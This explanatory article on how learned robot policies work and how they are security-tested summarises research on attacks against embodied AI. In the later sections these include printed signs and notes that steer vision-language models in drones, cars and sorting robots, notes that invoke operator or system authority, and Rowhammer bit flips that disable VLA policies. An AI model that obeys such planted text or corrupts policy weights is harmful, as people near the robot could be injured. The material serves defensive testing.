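# Robot policies and security testing: what a policy is, and what testing it from outside can show

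## How a learned robot is controlled

A robot policy is the function that takes what a robot senses and returns what it does next. For much of the history of industrial robots, engineers wrote this function by hand, often as a fixed sequence of positions that the machine repeated. In a learned robot, the function is a neural network. Training adjusts the network's millions or billions of numerical weights until its outputs fit the examples, or earn the rewards, that engineers supply. Because nobody writes down the rule the network ends up following, security tests mostly run the robot, or a simulation of it, under conditions an attacker might arrange and record what it does.

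One example is a robot arm with a gripper, mounted on a workbench. One camera hangs above the bench and another is on the arm's wrist, just behind the gripper. The bench holds a pair of scissors, a tray and some clutter, and someone has typed the instruction "put the scissors in the tray".

### From camera image to motor current

At the start of each control cycle, the two cameras each take an image, and a sensor in each joint measures the joint's angle. The images, joint angles and typed instruction make up the observation, which is everything the policy receives. The policy uses the observation to compute an action, which is the command it returns. On this arm, an action consists of a target angle for each joint and a target opening for the gripper.

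The policy does not drive the motors itself. As Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, describe the usual arrangement, policies for handling objects return a position and orientation for the gripper, and a separate controller carries it out. (On such a robot some ordinary geometry code first works out which joint angles put the gripper there.) In its simplest common form, the low-level controller does this for each joint:

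$$\tau = K_p\,(q^{*} - q) - K_d\,\dot q, \qquad i = \tau / k_t$$

Here $q^{*}$ is the target angle, $q$ the measured angle and $\dot q$ the joint's turning speed. The result $\tau$ is a torque, or turning force, and $i$ is the current that makes the motor produce it. $K_p$ and $K_d$ are constants that an engineer tunes, and $k_t$ is the torque the motor gives per ampere. If the elbow is at rest at 40 degrees, the policy sets a target of 42 and $K_p$ is 1 newton-metre per degree, the controller calculates a torque of 2 newton-metres. If the geared motor gives half a newton-metre per ampere, the controller sends 4 amperes. As the elbow approaches 42 degrees, the first term shrinks and the second slows the joint. Real controllers add corrections for gravity and friction, and limits on force and speed.

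This loop commonly repeats hundreds of times a second, and nothing in it represents scissors, trays or hands. If somebody's fingers are in the way of the target, the controller still pushes towards it, up to any limits its designers set.

Then the arm moves, and perhaps the scissors too, the cameras deliver new images, and the policy computes again. How often it can do this depends heavily on the size of the network. In the figures Kadam and Parsa collected, RT-2, a 2023 Google model whose largest version has 55 billion parameters, ran at one to three cycles a second. π0, a 3.3-billion-parameter model from the company Physical Intelligence, takes 73 milliseconds per computation on one desktop graphics card. It can still control robots at up to 50 commands a second because each computation returns a batch of future actions, called an action chunk.

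Engineers call this arrangement a closed loop because each action changes what the policy observes next. A program that labels photographs has no such loop, since its label for one photograph doesn't affect the next photograph. If the gripper closes a centimetre short and shoves the scissors against the rim of the tray, the next image shows them there, and the policy has to choose its next action from that position. Sometimes the policy recovers, because the new image shows the effect of its error, but sometimes one mistake leads to a worse one. The policy's output for a single image is therefore a poor guide to where the scissors will end up.

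Roboticists count in rollouts. A rollout is one complete run of a policy on a task, from a starting scene to success, failure or timeout. A 30-second rollout at 50 commands a second contains 1,500 commands. Two rollouts from what looks like the same scene can end differently because objects such as scissors are never in quite the same place, the light changes, and some policies choose their actions partly at random.

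### Imitation and reward

Most policies for arms like this one begin with imitation. A person repeatedly steers the arm by remote control to put the scissors in the tray, while a computer records each observation and the command the person gave at that moment. Training then runs the network on the recorded observations and adjusts its weights to bring its commands closer to the person's. The amount of data varies widely. ACT, a 2023 method for a pair of low-cost arms, learned fine skills from 50 demonstrations per task. π0 trained on about 10,000 hours of robot data, and LingBot-VLA, released in January 2026, trained on about 20,000.

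Training on recordings of skilled people has a weakness that shows up when the policy runs in a closed loop. Skilled people seldom fumble, so the recordings contain few images of scissors half out of the gripper. A policy that strays a little from the person's path reaches observations that no recording covers. Its training gives it little guidance there, so it may stray further. Dean Pomerleau ran into this problem in 1988 with ALVINN, a network that steered a van after training on human driving. The human driver had kept to the road, so the network had no examples of getting back to it. In a later remedy, DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), the learned policy drives, an expert gives the right action for every observation it reached, and the policy is trained again with those answers added to the data. The added data covers situations the policy gets into on its own, but not those that arise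 only because somebody arranges them.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy with a score instead of examples. The arm tries the task many times and earns a reward, say one point when the scissors lie in the tray, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. On a real arm this is slow, and early attempts break things, so it tends to come after imitation. RECAP, a method that Physical Intelligence applied to its π\*0.6 model in late 2025, combines the two. A value function estimates how well an attempt should go from a given point, and an action's "advantage" is the difference between that estimate and how the action turned out. The policy trains on demonstrations, its own attempts and experts' interventions, all labeled with the advantage, so it can learn from a bad attempt without copying it. The company tried this on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes.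 On the hardest of these tasks, Kadam and Parsa report, RECAP more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate, though it still relied on the experts.

A reward covers only what its designers thought to score. If a robot arm earns a reward whenever it gets scissors to a tray, training does not discourage it from carrying them blades first past someone's wrist.

### What a vision-language-action model adds

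A robot arm trained only on its own recordings can learn what "scissors" means only from those recordings. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, also learns from images and text from the web. Its builders take a vision-language model already trained on that web data and train it further on robot data so that it outputs actions. RT-2 introduced this approach in 2023 by writing robot actions as text tokens, the units a language model already produces.

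Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* describes a demonstration that impressed the RT-2 team. The researchers put a can of Coca-Cola near photographs of Snoop Dogg, Tom Cruise and Taylor Swift and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift, which it did. Karol Hausman, then a member of the team, has said that no robot data had included Swift, so the link between her name and face must have come from the web.

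It is less clear how much of this carries over into ordinary work. When Physical Intelligence removed parts of the training data for π0.5, its April 2025 model, it found that the web data helped mainly with objects missing from the robot data and had no statistically significant effect on overall task success. On LIBERO-Plus, a set of simulated tabletop tasks with deliberate disturbances, many of the tested models largely ignored the instruction. A VLA that puts the scissors in the tray on request may do so only because that is what usually happened on similar benches in its training data.

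The approach has nevertheless become standard. Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2 on 30 July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) presents it as a VLA that can control two-armed robots and a full humanoid "from feet to fingertips". Physical Intelligence's π0.7, of April 2026, accepts extra context such as an image of the next subgoal, and the company reports that it folded laundry on a robot it had not been trained to do that task with. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 has 3 billion parameters, and its training included 20,000 hours of first-person video recorded by people. The older π0.5 is still widely used as a base for further training, according to *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), which describes an entry to the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in simulated housework.

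That entry also shows a second way to run a robot. Its builders gave 14 of the tasks to an agent based on GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. The agent could solve some tasks that their learned policy could not. Agents of this kind write control code, choose among learned skills or direct a lower-level policy. The workbench arm has no such layer, so its controller carries out whatever the policy returns.

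### Accidents and attackers

Engineers distinguish safety, which concerns accidental harm, from security, which concerns harm that someone tries to cause. A robot arm may move in the same way in both kinds of failure. It is a safety failure if glare washes out the overhead image, the gripper closes in the wrong place, and the scissors slide off the bench onto a person's foot. It is a security failure if someone finds out that the arm drops the scissors over the edge whenever a printed card is in view, and then leaves the card on the bench.

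Accidental failures and deliberate attacks require different reasoning. If one ordinary scene in ten thousand makes the arm fumble, its owner can expect about one fumble in ten thousand runs and may decide to accept that. But an attacker who finds the scene can recreate it repeatedly, making the arm fumble far more often.

Safety measures may fail against someone who tries to defeat them. Parada reports that Gemini Robotics ER 2, the reasoning model that accompanies the new VLA, detects nearby people better than its predecessors and can bring the robot to a safe stop when someone comes too close. This helps protect against accidents, but it depends on the model detecting the person, and a determined attacker could target that detection.

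Testing requires a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Without limits on what the attacker can do, they could move the scissors by hand and not need the robot at all. A threat model for the workbench might describe a visitor who wants the scissors on the floor, knows the make of the robot and roughly where the cameras point, and can place objects on the bench but cannot alter the instruction, the network or its training data. If the same visitor also had a minute at the keyboard, a test that used only printed cards would no longer cover the danger.

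What a person knows about a policy often depends on their access to it. With white-box access, they can read the policy's weights and intermediate computations, and can calculate gradients. A gradient shows, for every pixel in the overhead image, how far and in which direction the commanded angles would shift if that pixel became slightly brighter. A person can use this information to calculate a disruptive pattern. With black-box access, they can only choose the inputs and see the outputs, so they have to find a disruptive pattern by trial and error.

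Both kinds of access are now available. Physical Intelligence published the weights of π0.5 in September 2025, and NVIDIA distributes GR00T N1.7 under an open licence. Google DeepMind restricts its on-robot VLA to selected trusted testers, according to the model card, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026). Commercial access is also moving towards the black box. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened a service, described in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), that lets customers upload their own robot data, train one of the company's latest models on it and run the result through a hosted gateway. Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal* compares such services with those that sell access to language models. The customer sends images and other sensor readings and receives a list of actions, but cannot see the weights.

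The owner of a robot arm can easily know less about its policy than an attacker does. If a company trains π0.5 further and doesn't release the result, its customers can observe only the policy's inputs and outputs, while anyone can study the public model the company started from.

Suppose the owner of the workbench arm cannot look inside its network. She can still arrange the scissors and the tray however she likes, tape cards to the bench, type strange instructions, and watch as many rollouts as she has time for. What can she conclude from these tests about how the arm will act when an attacker chooses what its cameras see?

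## The policy as a function from observations to actions

The owner of the workbench arm has to decide what she is testing before she can conclude anything from her tests. "The robot's policy" might mean the file of weights that came with the arm, the network as it runs on her computer, or everything between the cameras and the motors. A result for one of these may not hold for the others.

### From states to histories

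The simplest definition comes from the theory of sequential decisions. Let the state $s_t$ contain everything about the bench at time $t$ that affects what happens next, such as where the scissors lie, how slippery they are and how fast each joint is turning. A policy $\pi$ assigns an action to every state:

$$a_t = \pi(s_t)$$

Mathematicians call this setting a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, so a policy that receives the full state does not need memory.

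No real arm receives the full state. The camera images don't show friction, and the forearm often blocks the overhead camera's view of the bench beneath it. The matching theory is that of the partially observable Markov decision process, whose general framework Karl Johan Åström described in 1965. A state still exists and still governs what happens, but the policy receives only observations that depend on it. It can therefore draw on the history $h_t$, meaning every observation so far and every action already taken:

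$$h_t = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(h_t)$$

The history matters because different pasts can lead to the same current image. Suppose two sheets of paper lie on the bench, and someone slides the scissors under the left one while the cameras are running. The next images look the same as if the scissors had gone under the right one, so only the earlier images show where to reach. *Memory Without Curation* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that dusts a table. The robot moves objects aside, wipes, and then has to put them back, although the current image no longer shows where they stood.

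Many VLAs use only the latest observation. They still fit the definition, because a function of the observation history can ignore everything but the last entry. A tester who knows that a policy works this way can recreate its situation by recreating one observation. But she can't easily confirm from outside that the policy has no hidden memory.

### Where chance comes in

A policy that assigns one fixed action to each history can be too rigid, even when it has the whole history available. Suppose a mug stands between the gripper and the scissors, and the people who recorded the demonstrations went round it on the left about as often as on the right. A network trained to return a single path close to all the examples may average the two routes and run into the mug. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reconstruction*, give this averaging as one reason to have networks produce discrete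 tokens, which can represent both routes.

The general definition therefore makes a policy return a probability distribution over actions, from which the robot's computer draws one:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t)$$

A policy that always returns the same action for the same history is the special case in which one action has all the probability.

A policy that produces tokens draws them one at a time. The network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the program picks one, and the network computes the probabilities for the next position with that choice added to its input. A decoder then converts the finished sequence into joint commands. In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues encoded several actions at once in eight tokens, each from a vocabulary of 128, which allows $128^8$, or about 72 million billion, sequences. Their policies routinely produced sequences that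 no demonstration contained, and some of these still decoded into sensible motions. If the program always picks the most probable token, the randomness disappears, although the weights are the same.

Diffusion and flow-matching models, the family to which π0 and π0.5 belong, start from random numbers and refine them into actions. In flow matching, the network computes a velocity $v_\theta$, which gives the direction and speed at which the numbers should change. The program follows it from pure noise $z$ at $\tau = 1$ to finished actions at $\tau = 0$, often in about ten steps:

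$$\frac{dy_\tau}{d\tau} = v_\theta(y_\tau, \tau, o), \qquad y_1 = z, \qquad y_0 = F(o, z)$$

*LoRN* (2026) writes a policy with frozen weights as $F(o, z)$, where the observation $o$ and the starting noise $z$ together determine the output. Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026) note in *You've Got a Golden Ticket* that when refinement is deterministic in this way, the starting noise is the policy's only source of randomness. Other programs also add fresh noise at each refinement step.

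Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *$\widetilde{\varepsilon}$*, found that in π0, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, the same starting noise tended to push the actions in the same direction whatever the images and instruction were. Using 64 noise samples and 120 inputs, they compared the direction of each push with the noise's average over time. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.98, 0.96 and 0.87 for the three models. An unlucky draw can thus carry the gripper to one side for a whole stretch of movement instead of averaging out. When the team retrained π0.5 to depend less on the noise and subtracted the noise's average before each computation, success on a real robot rose from 40% to 68%.

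Patil and colleagues kept the weights fixed and searched for one good noise vector to use every time. They found one that beat randomly drawn noise in 46 of 51 tasks. Anyone who can set the noise can therefore change what the robot does without changing the network, and could presumably search for a bad vector as easily as a good one.

Randomness also affects how to interpret a repeated test. Computers generate random numbers from a seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence. *Forward Dynamics Models* (2026), for example, sets its default evaluation seed to 42. Fixing the seed makes a result reproducible, but if the owner always uses the same one, she may never see the draw that sends her scissors off the bench.

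### Several actions at a time

Most current policies return an action chunk. *PACE* (2026) writes the chunk from the $i$-th computation as

$$A_i = (a_{i,1}, a_{i,2}, \dots, a_{i,L})$$

where $L$ is the prediction horizon, the number of actions in the chunk. The robot carries out the first $h$ of them, the execution horizon, then takes a new observation and throws the rest away. *Forward Dynamics Models* lists defaults of 50 actions predicted and 24 executed on one simulated benchmark, and for one of its models 15 predicted and 10 executed on LIBERO, the standard set of simulated tabletop tasks that LIBERO-Plus disturbs.

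Suppose the workbench arm receives chunks of 50 actions and carries out 50 commands a second. If it executes whole chunks, it moves for a second at a time based on one pair of images. If somebody slides the scissors ten centimetres along the bench just after the cameras take their pictures, the gripper will close on nothing. If the arm executes only the first five actions of each chunk ($h = 5$), it gets new images every tenth of a second.

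Changing $h$ has large effects and requires no retraining. *Mamba-based Selective State Space Modeling Improves the Accuracy-Complexity Tradeoff* (2026) measured SmolVLA, a small open VLA, on LIBERO with chunks of 50 actions. SmolVLA succeeded in 75.9% of rollouts when it took a new observation after every action, 71.0% when it did so after every 25 actions, and 53.9% when it did so after all 50. More frequent observation isn't always better. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026) explains that it requires more computation and creates more joins between separately computed chunks. Chen and colleagues got their best results at moderate horizons, and mostly used chunks of eight actions, executing either four or all eight.

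When a policy outputs actions in chunks, the network may use only the latest observation while the robot acts on an older one. Halfway through a one-second chunk, the command sent to the elbow depends on images from half a second ago, not on what the cameras show now.

### How many inputs there are

Suppose the arm's software shrinks each camera image to 224 by 224 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel. Two images then make $2 \times 224 \times 224 \times 3 = 301{,}056$ numbers. Each can take 256 values, so the number of distinct pairs of images is

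$$256^{301{,}056} \approx 10^{725{,}000}$$

The joint angles and the instruction further multiply the number of possible inputs, and a policy with memory takes sequences of these inputs. The output is small by comparison. A chunk of 50 steps, each with six joint angles and a gripper opening, contains 350 numbers.

In principle, a policy without memory is a table with at least $10^{725{,}000}$ rows, each giving a distribution over chunks. A machine that tried a million pairs of images a second for a century would cover about $3 \times 10^{15}$ rows. This comparison exaggerates the difficulty somewhat, because nearly all of the possible pairs look like television static and would never come from a camera above a bench, and many of the rest differ too slightly for anyone to notice. But an attacker isn't limited to ordinary scenes, and the definition doesn't require a policy to return similar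 actions for similar images. The owner can check only a tiny fraction of the rows and has to infer the rest.

### Same weights, different function

Around the learned network runs a wrapper, the code that prepares its inputs and carries out its outputs. The wrapper shrinks the images, rescales the joint angles, starts the network, converts what comes back into degrees and decides how much of a chunk to execute. Tai (2026), in *Same Weights, Different Robot*, writes the whole chain as one function. With $u_t$ for the network's output in its own rescaled units, it is

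$$a_t = C(U_k(u_t)), \qquad u_t \sim f_\theta(I(h_t))$$

Here $I$ prepares the images and text, and $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$. $U_k$ converts the output into physical units using a stored set of statistics labelled $k$, and $C$ contains conventions such as the control rate and which number means "open gripper". Tai counts two installations as the same policy only if they give the same distribution of physical actions for every admissible history, which identical weights don't guarantee.

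The conversion $U_k$ shows why. Networks train more easily when all their outputs fall in a similar range, so engineers rescale the recorded actions first and undo the rescaling when the robot runs. A common method uses the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data for each joint:

$$U_k(u) = q_{01} + u\,(q_{99} - q_{01})$$

Suppose the elbow targets in the arm's training data ran from 20 to 60 degrees. If the network returns 0.55, the wrapper computes $20 + 0.55 \times 40 = 42$ degrees. If someone installs the statistics of a related data set, in which the elbow ran from 10 to 90 degrees, the same 0.55 becomes 54 degrees. With the elbow at rest at 40 degrees, the controller from the first example would command 14 newton-metres of torque instead of 2.

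Tai tested such a mix-up by replaying recorded demonstrations in a simulator. On one group of LIBERO tasks, all 28 replays succeeded with the right statistics, but only 2 of 28 succeeded with plausible but wrong ones. No network ran during these replays, so they isolate the conversion but don't show whether a policy that receives new images would correct part of the error. The security concern is that someone who can edit one small settings file can change the policy while every check on the weights still passes.

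Other parts of the wrapper cause failures just as large. In *vla-eval*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the published scores of six VLAs. One of them, X-VLA, fell from 97.8% success to 42% on LIBERO when the wrapper took the arm's position from the wrong source. Treating target positions as changes in position, or the reverse, gave 0% success. Both are lists of seven numbers, so nothing in the data reveals the mistake. Leaving out a crop of OpenVLA's images that its paper doesn't mention lowered the score by about three points. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) warns that a modified version of a standard library silently changes how OpenVLA behaves.

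Moving a camera leaves the function from images to actions unchanged but changes which images a given scene produces, so the arm may act differently in the same physical situation. In results that Lee and colleagues collected, OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, succeeded in 96.8% of standard LIBERO rollouts and 55.6% of rollouts with LIBERO-Plus's camera changes. The original OpenVLA's success rate fell from 76.5% to 0.8%. If the owner knocks the overhead camera while dusting, her old test results may no longer apply.

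Delay changes the function too. Engineers measure it in control steps by dividing the computing time by the time between commands and rounding down. For π0, 73 milliseconds of computing at 50 commands a second is a delay of three steps. If the arm keeps moving while the network computes, each new chunk is based on an image that is already out of date. *DelayOPSD* (2026) compared the actions a policy computes from the older image with those from the current one. They differed little on recordings of experts but a great deal in the policy's own delayed rollouts, especially the failed ones, so replaying expert recordings would have hidden much of the problem. The way the wrapper handles delay also affects performance. In *VLALagBench* (2026), with a delay of 50 milliseconds, refreshing the chunk at every control step raised π0.5's success at setting an object down from 51.5% to 70.0% at one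 test speed.

Engineers often store weights and do arithmetic with fewer digits to save time and memory, which shifts the outputs slightly. *vla.cpp* (2026) checks new software for running VLAs by fixing the weights, images and noise and comparing the resulting actions number by number. But it uses rollouts to judge reduced precision. That seems right for the scissors, since the same small error may have no effect in mid-air but make the grasp fail.

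A test result should therefore describe the full setup, since a result such as "π0.5 passed" omits most of it. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends recording the numerical precision, image resolution, camera views, prediction and execution horizons, refinement steps, computing device, other workload on that device, and network connection. The rescaling statistics should be recorded too.

### What the policy is not

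The controller from the first example would push just as hard towards a target set by a person with a joystick. Often, another layer sits between the policy and the controller. PickNik's *Connect a VLA Policy to the ExecutePolicy Behavior*, a guide to the company's robot software, describes checks that reject any chunk that would break a joint limit or hit an object in the software's model of the scene. For a simple gripper, the software only keeps targets within the mechanical range, so a policy can open the gripper while it is holding something. A tester who records commands before these checks may find dangerous outputs that a tester who watches the arm never sees. Both results can be correct if each tester states where she measured.

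A task planner works at a coarser level and does not have to specify details such as how far the robot's elbow should bend. Given "clear the bench", it might return "put the scissors in the tray" and then "wipe the surface".

People sometimes describe a policy by its training objective, as when they say that an arm "wants" to match its demonstrators or to earn reward. The objective is the score that training is meant to improve, while the policy is the function that training produces, and a better score does not always mean better performance on the task. Engineers save several versions of a policy during training and need to choose one. *RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) shows that ranking these versions by average error on held-out demonstrations can give a different order from ranking them by success on the task, partly because the average error penalises a deviation equally whether or not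 the policy can recover from it.

The weights file is only one part of the policy. Microsoft's *LeRobot ACT Policy Inference*, a guide to running one policy on an industrial arm, lists a download with a 197-megabyte weights file and separate files for rescaling inputs and outputs. A setting chosen when the program starts determines whether the outputs mean new joint positions or changes to the current ones.

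### Memory, learning and planners

The definition covers policies with memory, because it already starts from the history. Wu and colleagues' system, Imprint, compresses past images, actions and joint readings into a fixed number of memory values $m_t$, and the network then computes its actions from the current observation and $m_t$. They report gains in success of 47.4% on a simulated benchmark that requires memory and 50% on three real tasks, compared with the same VLA without memory. Memory complicates testing. Putting the scissors back in the same place no longer recreates the policy's input, because $m_t$ may contain traces of what happened earlier. At the start of each run, PickNik's software sends the policy's program a signal to clear such traces. If the program didn't clear them, one rollout could affect the outcome of the next.

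A policy that keeps learning after deployment is harder to describe as a single fixed function. *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026) works towards a policy that stays under reinforcement learning and so always runs with exploratory noise. It is more practical to treat each update of the weights as a new policy than to treat the entire learning system as one policy whose history includes every reward since the factory. The second definition is consistent, but it is of little use to the owner, who can never reproduce the same history. Under the first, tests run on Monday apply to the policy as it was that day. How much they show about Friday's policy depends on what the arm learned in between, and an attacker who can influence that experience can influence Friday's policy.

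Learning can also change the policy while the VLA's weights stay frozen. *LoRN* describes a method in which a second, smaller network learns to choose the starting noise $z$ for each observation $o$. The robot then carries out $F(o, z)$, and because $z$ now depends on $o$, this is a new function from observations to actions. The small network's action is the noise it chooses, and its environment includes the VLA as well as the arm and the bench.

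Being free to choose the boundary also helps when a planner instructs a second policy. Suppose a planner turns "tidy up" into "put the scissors in the tray" and passes this to the VLA. The planner is a function from goals and images to instructions, and the VLA is a function from instructions and images to joint targets. Together they form a third function, from the owner's words and the camera images to the arm's movements. If the owner has tested only the VLA, with instructions she typed herself, she has not tested how it responds to the instructions the planner will write when an attacker's card is in view.

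### A language model at the controls

A general language model can also drive a robot through tool calls, which are structured requests that a program turns into movement. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, tested how well this works with twelve models from several companies. The models were given control of simple simulated devices and of a simulated four-legged robot, humanoid and arm, and some trials used a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. Depending on the test, a model could command the motors or the gripper directly, write a control program in Python, steer an existing policy, or train a new policy by reinforcement learning.

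The language model's role differs in each of these arrangements. Under direct control, the model and its wrapper are the policy. The observation includes the prompt and the conversation so far, and the action is the tool call. When the model writes a program, usually in the form `controller(obs) -> action`, the program is the policy and the model acts as its engineer. When the model trains a network, it designs the reward and the training, and the trained network is the policy. Testing the language model alone would not cover the program or the trained network.

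The arrangements also differ in speed. Controlling the legged robots in real time would have required about 83 decisions a second, but the models made only 0.2 to 0.4. In those tests, the researchers paused the simulator while a model computed its next command. The scores therefore estimate how a much faster model might perform. The policy tested is still too slow to keep a real legged robot upright.

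The researchers tested the models' control of the arm on 40 LIBERO tasks, with five trials each. The models received images and gripper readings and returned seven-number movement commands. Under this direct control, they completed between 0 and 5.5% of trials, and Claude Mythos Preview completed the most. In a second arrangement, a VLA called MolmoAct proposed each movement and the language model could accept, change or replace it. Every model did far better than under direct control but worse than MolmoAct did alone. Mythos Preview fell further below MolmoAct's unsupervised result than two older Claude models did because it overrode good proposals too often.

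The strongest supervisors helped on three new tasks that MolmoAct could not complete alone, and Mythos Preview solved a significant share. The size of the gain is uncertain because each model had only 36 trials. Still, supervision made the combined policy worse on familiar tasks and better on some unfamiliar ones, which a tester could not have worked out from either part alone.

The wrapper mattered here as much as it does for a VLA. Berman and colleagues avoided one provider because it silently limited each request to 50 images, and they used only one provider for another model because others ran it at lower precision. They also tested a small cursor that the models could move over the gripper camera's image to ask which object was at that point and how far away it was. On a subset of ten tasks, Mythos Preview's success rate under direct control rose from 6% to 32% with the cursor, with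 no change to its weights.

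## In what sense the policy is the robot's "brain"

Journalists and robotics companies often call the policy a robot's brain. For security, the word has a fairly narrow meaning. The policy is the part that turns inputs into motion, and anyone nearby can influence those inputs. On the workbench, the cameras record a card that a visitor has left beside the tray, but they don't choose any movement, and the joint controllers receive only target angles. The card can therefore change what the arm does only through the policy.

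*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 58 attacks and 61 defences, contrasts older robots, which mostly took structured goals and sensor readings, with robots built on large pretrained models. The newer robots may also take in free text, signs in the room, stored conversations and messages from other robots, and any of these can end up affecting a movement. An attacker can therefore affect how the robot moves by misleading the model, without breaking into the motor controllers.

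A VLA also gives engineers fewer places to catch the problem. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) contrasts VLAs with the traditional design, in which separate modules handle perception, planning and control. An engineer can inspect what passes between those modules, such as a list of objects and their positions, and reject a list that puts the scissors in mid-air, but a VLA may not produce such a list.

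But the policy is only one of the places where an attack can begin. Liu and colleagues classify attacks by the earliest point at which the attacker makes something in the system untrustworthy, and list twelve such points. For the workbench arm, most of these involve changing what the policy observes, changing the policy itself, or taking over the robot's computer and bypassing the policy. The scissors may land on the floor in all three cases, so a tester can't tell from the outcome alone which part failed.

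### Changing what the policy observes

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed misleading signs in front of drones and cars that used vision-language models to make decisions. Their attacker has black-box access and can query the same model beforehand. The attacker also knows the robot's task and standing instructions, but cannot touch the vehicle or its software. A search program varied the wording and appearance of the signs and kept those that worked on many photographs of a scene.

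The team then tried the signs on photographs the search had not used. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, gave the attacker's chosen answer in 71% of drone landings, 91% of drone searches for a particular car and 82% of driving decisions. Without a sign, the figures were 0%, 0% and 2%. InternVL, a smaller open model, gave the attacker's answer in 51% to 67% of cases with a sign, but also in 15% to 33% without one. In driving, the sign raised InternVL's rate from 33% to 51%, only about 18 percentage points, so the 51% alone would greatly overstate the sign's effect.

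In a flight simulator, a drone choosing between a clear roof and a debris-covered one always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign. With a sign on the debris-covered roof, it went there in 92% of runs. Another test used photographs from the camera of a small robot car whose way was blocked by a second car. GPT-4o chose to proceed 4% of the time with no sign, 88% with a printed sign on the blocking car and 92.5% with a sign beside it. One of its explanations mentioned a possible collision but still recommended driving on because the sign suggested it was safe.

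For the runs without a sign, the researchers also removed the objects that had held the signs, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the words from the effect of having something extra in view. Another test, on the landing task, does show that wording mattered. Signs with poorly chosen words succeeded 6% of the time, compared with 25.5% for signs with better words in plain colours. Adjusting the appearance of the better signs raised this to 73%. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* notes that it is not yet clear why appearance can decide the result.

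*Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) included the missing comparison. Every scene had a printed note on a table with three coloured baskets and plastic fruit and vegetables, and in some scenes the note was a harmless "Have a nice day!". A model received an overhead photograph and a sorting command, and returned a plan that named an item and a basket. The attacker could only leave a note, and the team did not tune its 20 attack notes to any model. The team tested all 21 notes with three table layouts, three versions of the command and three models, repeating each combination ten times, for a total of 5,670 trials.

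The harmless note never produced an attacker's outcome. The attack notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. These averages combine very different notes. Notes that resembled ordinary labels never worked on any model, while notes that invoked the authority of an operator, a system or a safety rule worked on GPT-4o and Gemini in 57% to 80% of trials, depending on the command. All three models did worst when the command spelled out the complete sorting rule. The researchers suggest this is because an explicit rule gives a note something to overwrite.

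The number of trials makes the evidence look broader than it is. The ten repeats used the setting that makes a model's answers least random, so the study covers 567 distinct combinations of model, photograph and command. No arm moved. Both studies tested models that choose between a few named options, as a planner does, and all of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Neither tested a VLA that returns joint targets. The results matter to the owner of the workbench arm if a planner of this kind writes its instructions, but they don't show whether a VLA such as π0.5 would respond to a written note. An attacker could also try a pattern with no words.

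### Changing the policy itself

Someone who can reach the computer's memory can leave the bench alone and alter the weights. Many robots store each weight as a whole number $q$ between −128 and 127, written in eight binary digits, with a scale $s$ that a group of weights shares. The network uses the product $qs$. If one digit flips and turns $q$ into $q'$, the weight changes by

$$\Delta = (q' - q)\,s$$

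Suppose $q$ is 5 and $s$ is 0.001, so the weight is 0.005. Flipping the highest binary digit below the sign turns 5 into 69 and the weight into 0.069. Flipping the sign digit instead gives −123 and a weight of −0.123.

A program can exploit Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips, to flip bits it has no permission to change. It does this by repeatedly accessing neighboring memory cells. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, asked how few flips would make a VLA fail. Their attacker has white-box access and runs a program on a machine that shares memory with the policy, but cannot change the policy's inputs or training. They used gradients to choose the bits with the most effect on the robot's actions.

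The number of flips needed to make a policy fail depended heavily on how it produces its actions. OpenVLA, which generates them as tokens, fell from 88% success to 0 successes in 50 rollouts after three flips on one group of LIBERO tasks. Each action changed modestly, but the errors built up over about 200 steps. The other three groups took five, two and one flips. A single flip was enough for OpenVLA-OFT, which computes its actions directly. The flow-matching models took far more, about 100 for π0 and 300 for π0.5. Randomly placed flips did little damage, and 300 of them left OpenVLA near its usual success rate.

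The researchers also tested a version of π0.5 on a real arm that had to put a block in a bowl. It succeeded in 14 of 20 trials with its normal weights, 16 of 20 with 100 random flips and none of 20 with 100 chosen flips. This shows that a small change to the weights can stop a real robot from doing its task, but the team wrote the altered values into the network directly instead of causing faults in the memory chips. Also, 99 of the 100 chosen flips were in the layer that outputs the actions, while the random flips were spread across the whole network, so the choice of layer, rather than the choice of digits, may explain some of the difference.

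Earlier hardware research, cited by Gao and colleagues, produced eight flips in a graphics card's memory. That would be enough for the token-based and direct policies if an attacker could flip the right digits, but it is far short of 100. Gao's team also tried to create a backdoor, a set of flips that would affect the policy only when a certain pattern was in view. The attempt failed because the policy also stopped working when the pattern was absent.

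Such flips make the owner's earlier rollouts out of date. Checking the weights file might not reveal the flips, because those in working memory leave the file on disk unchanged.

### Taking over the robot's computer

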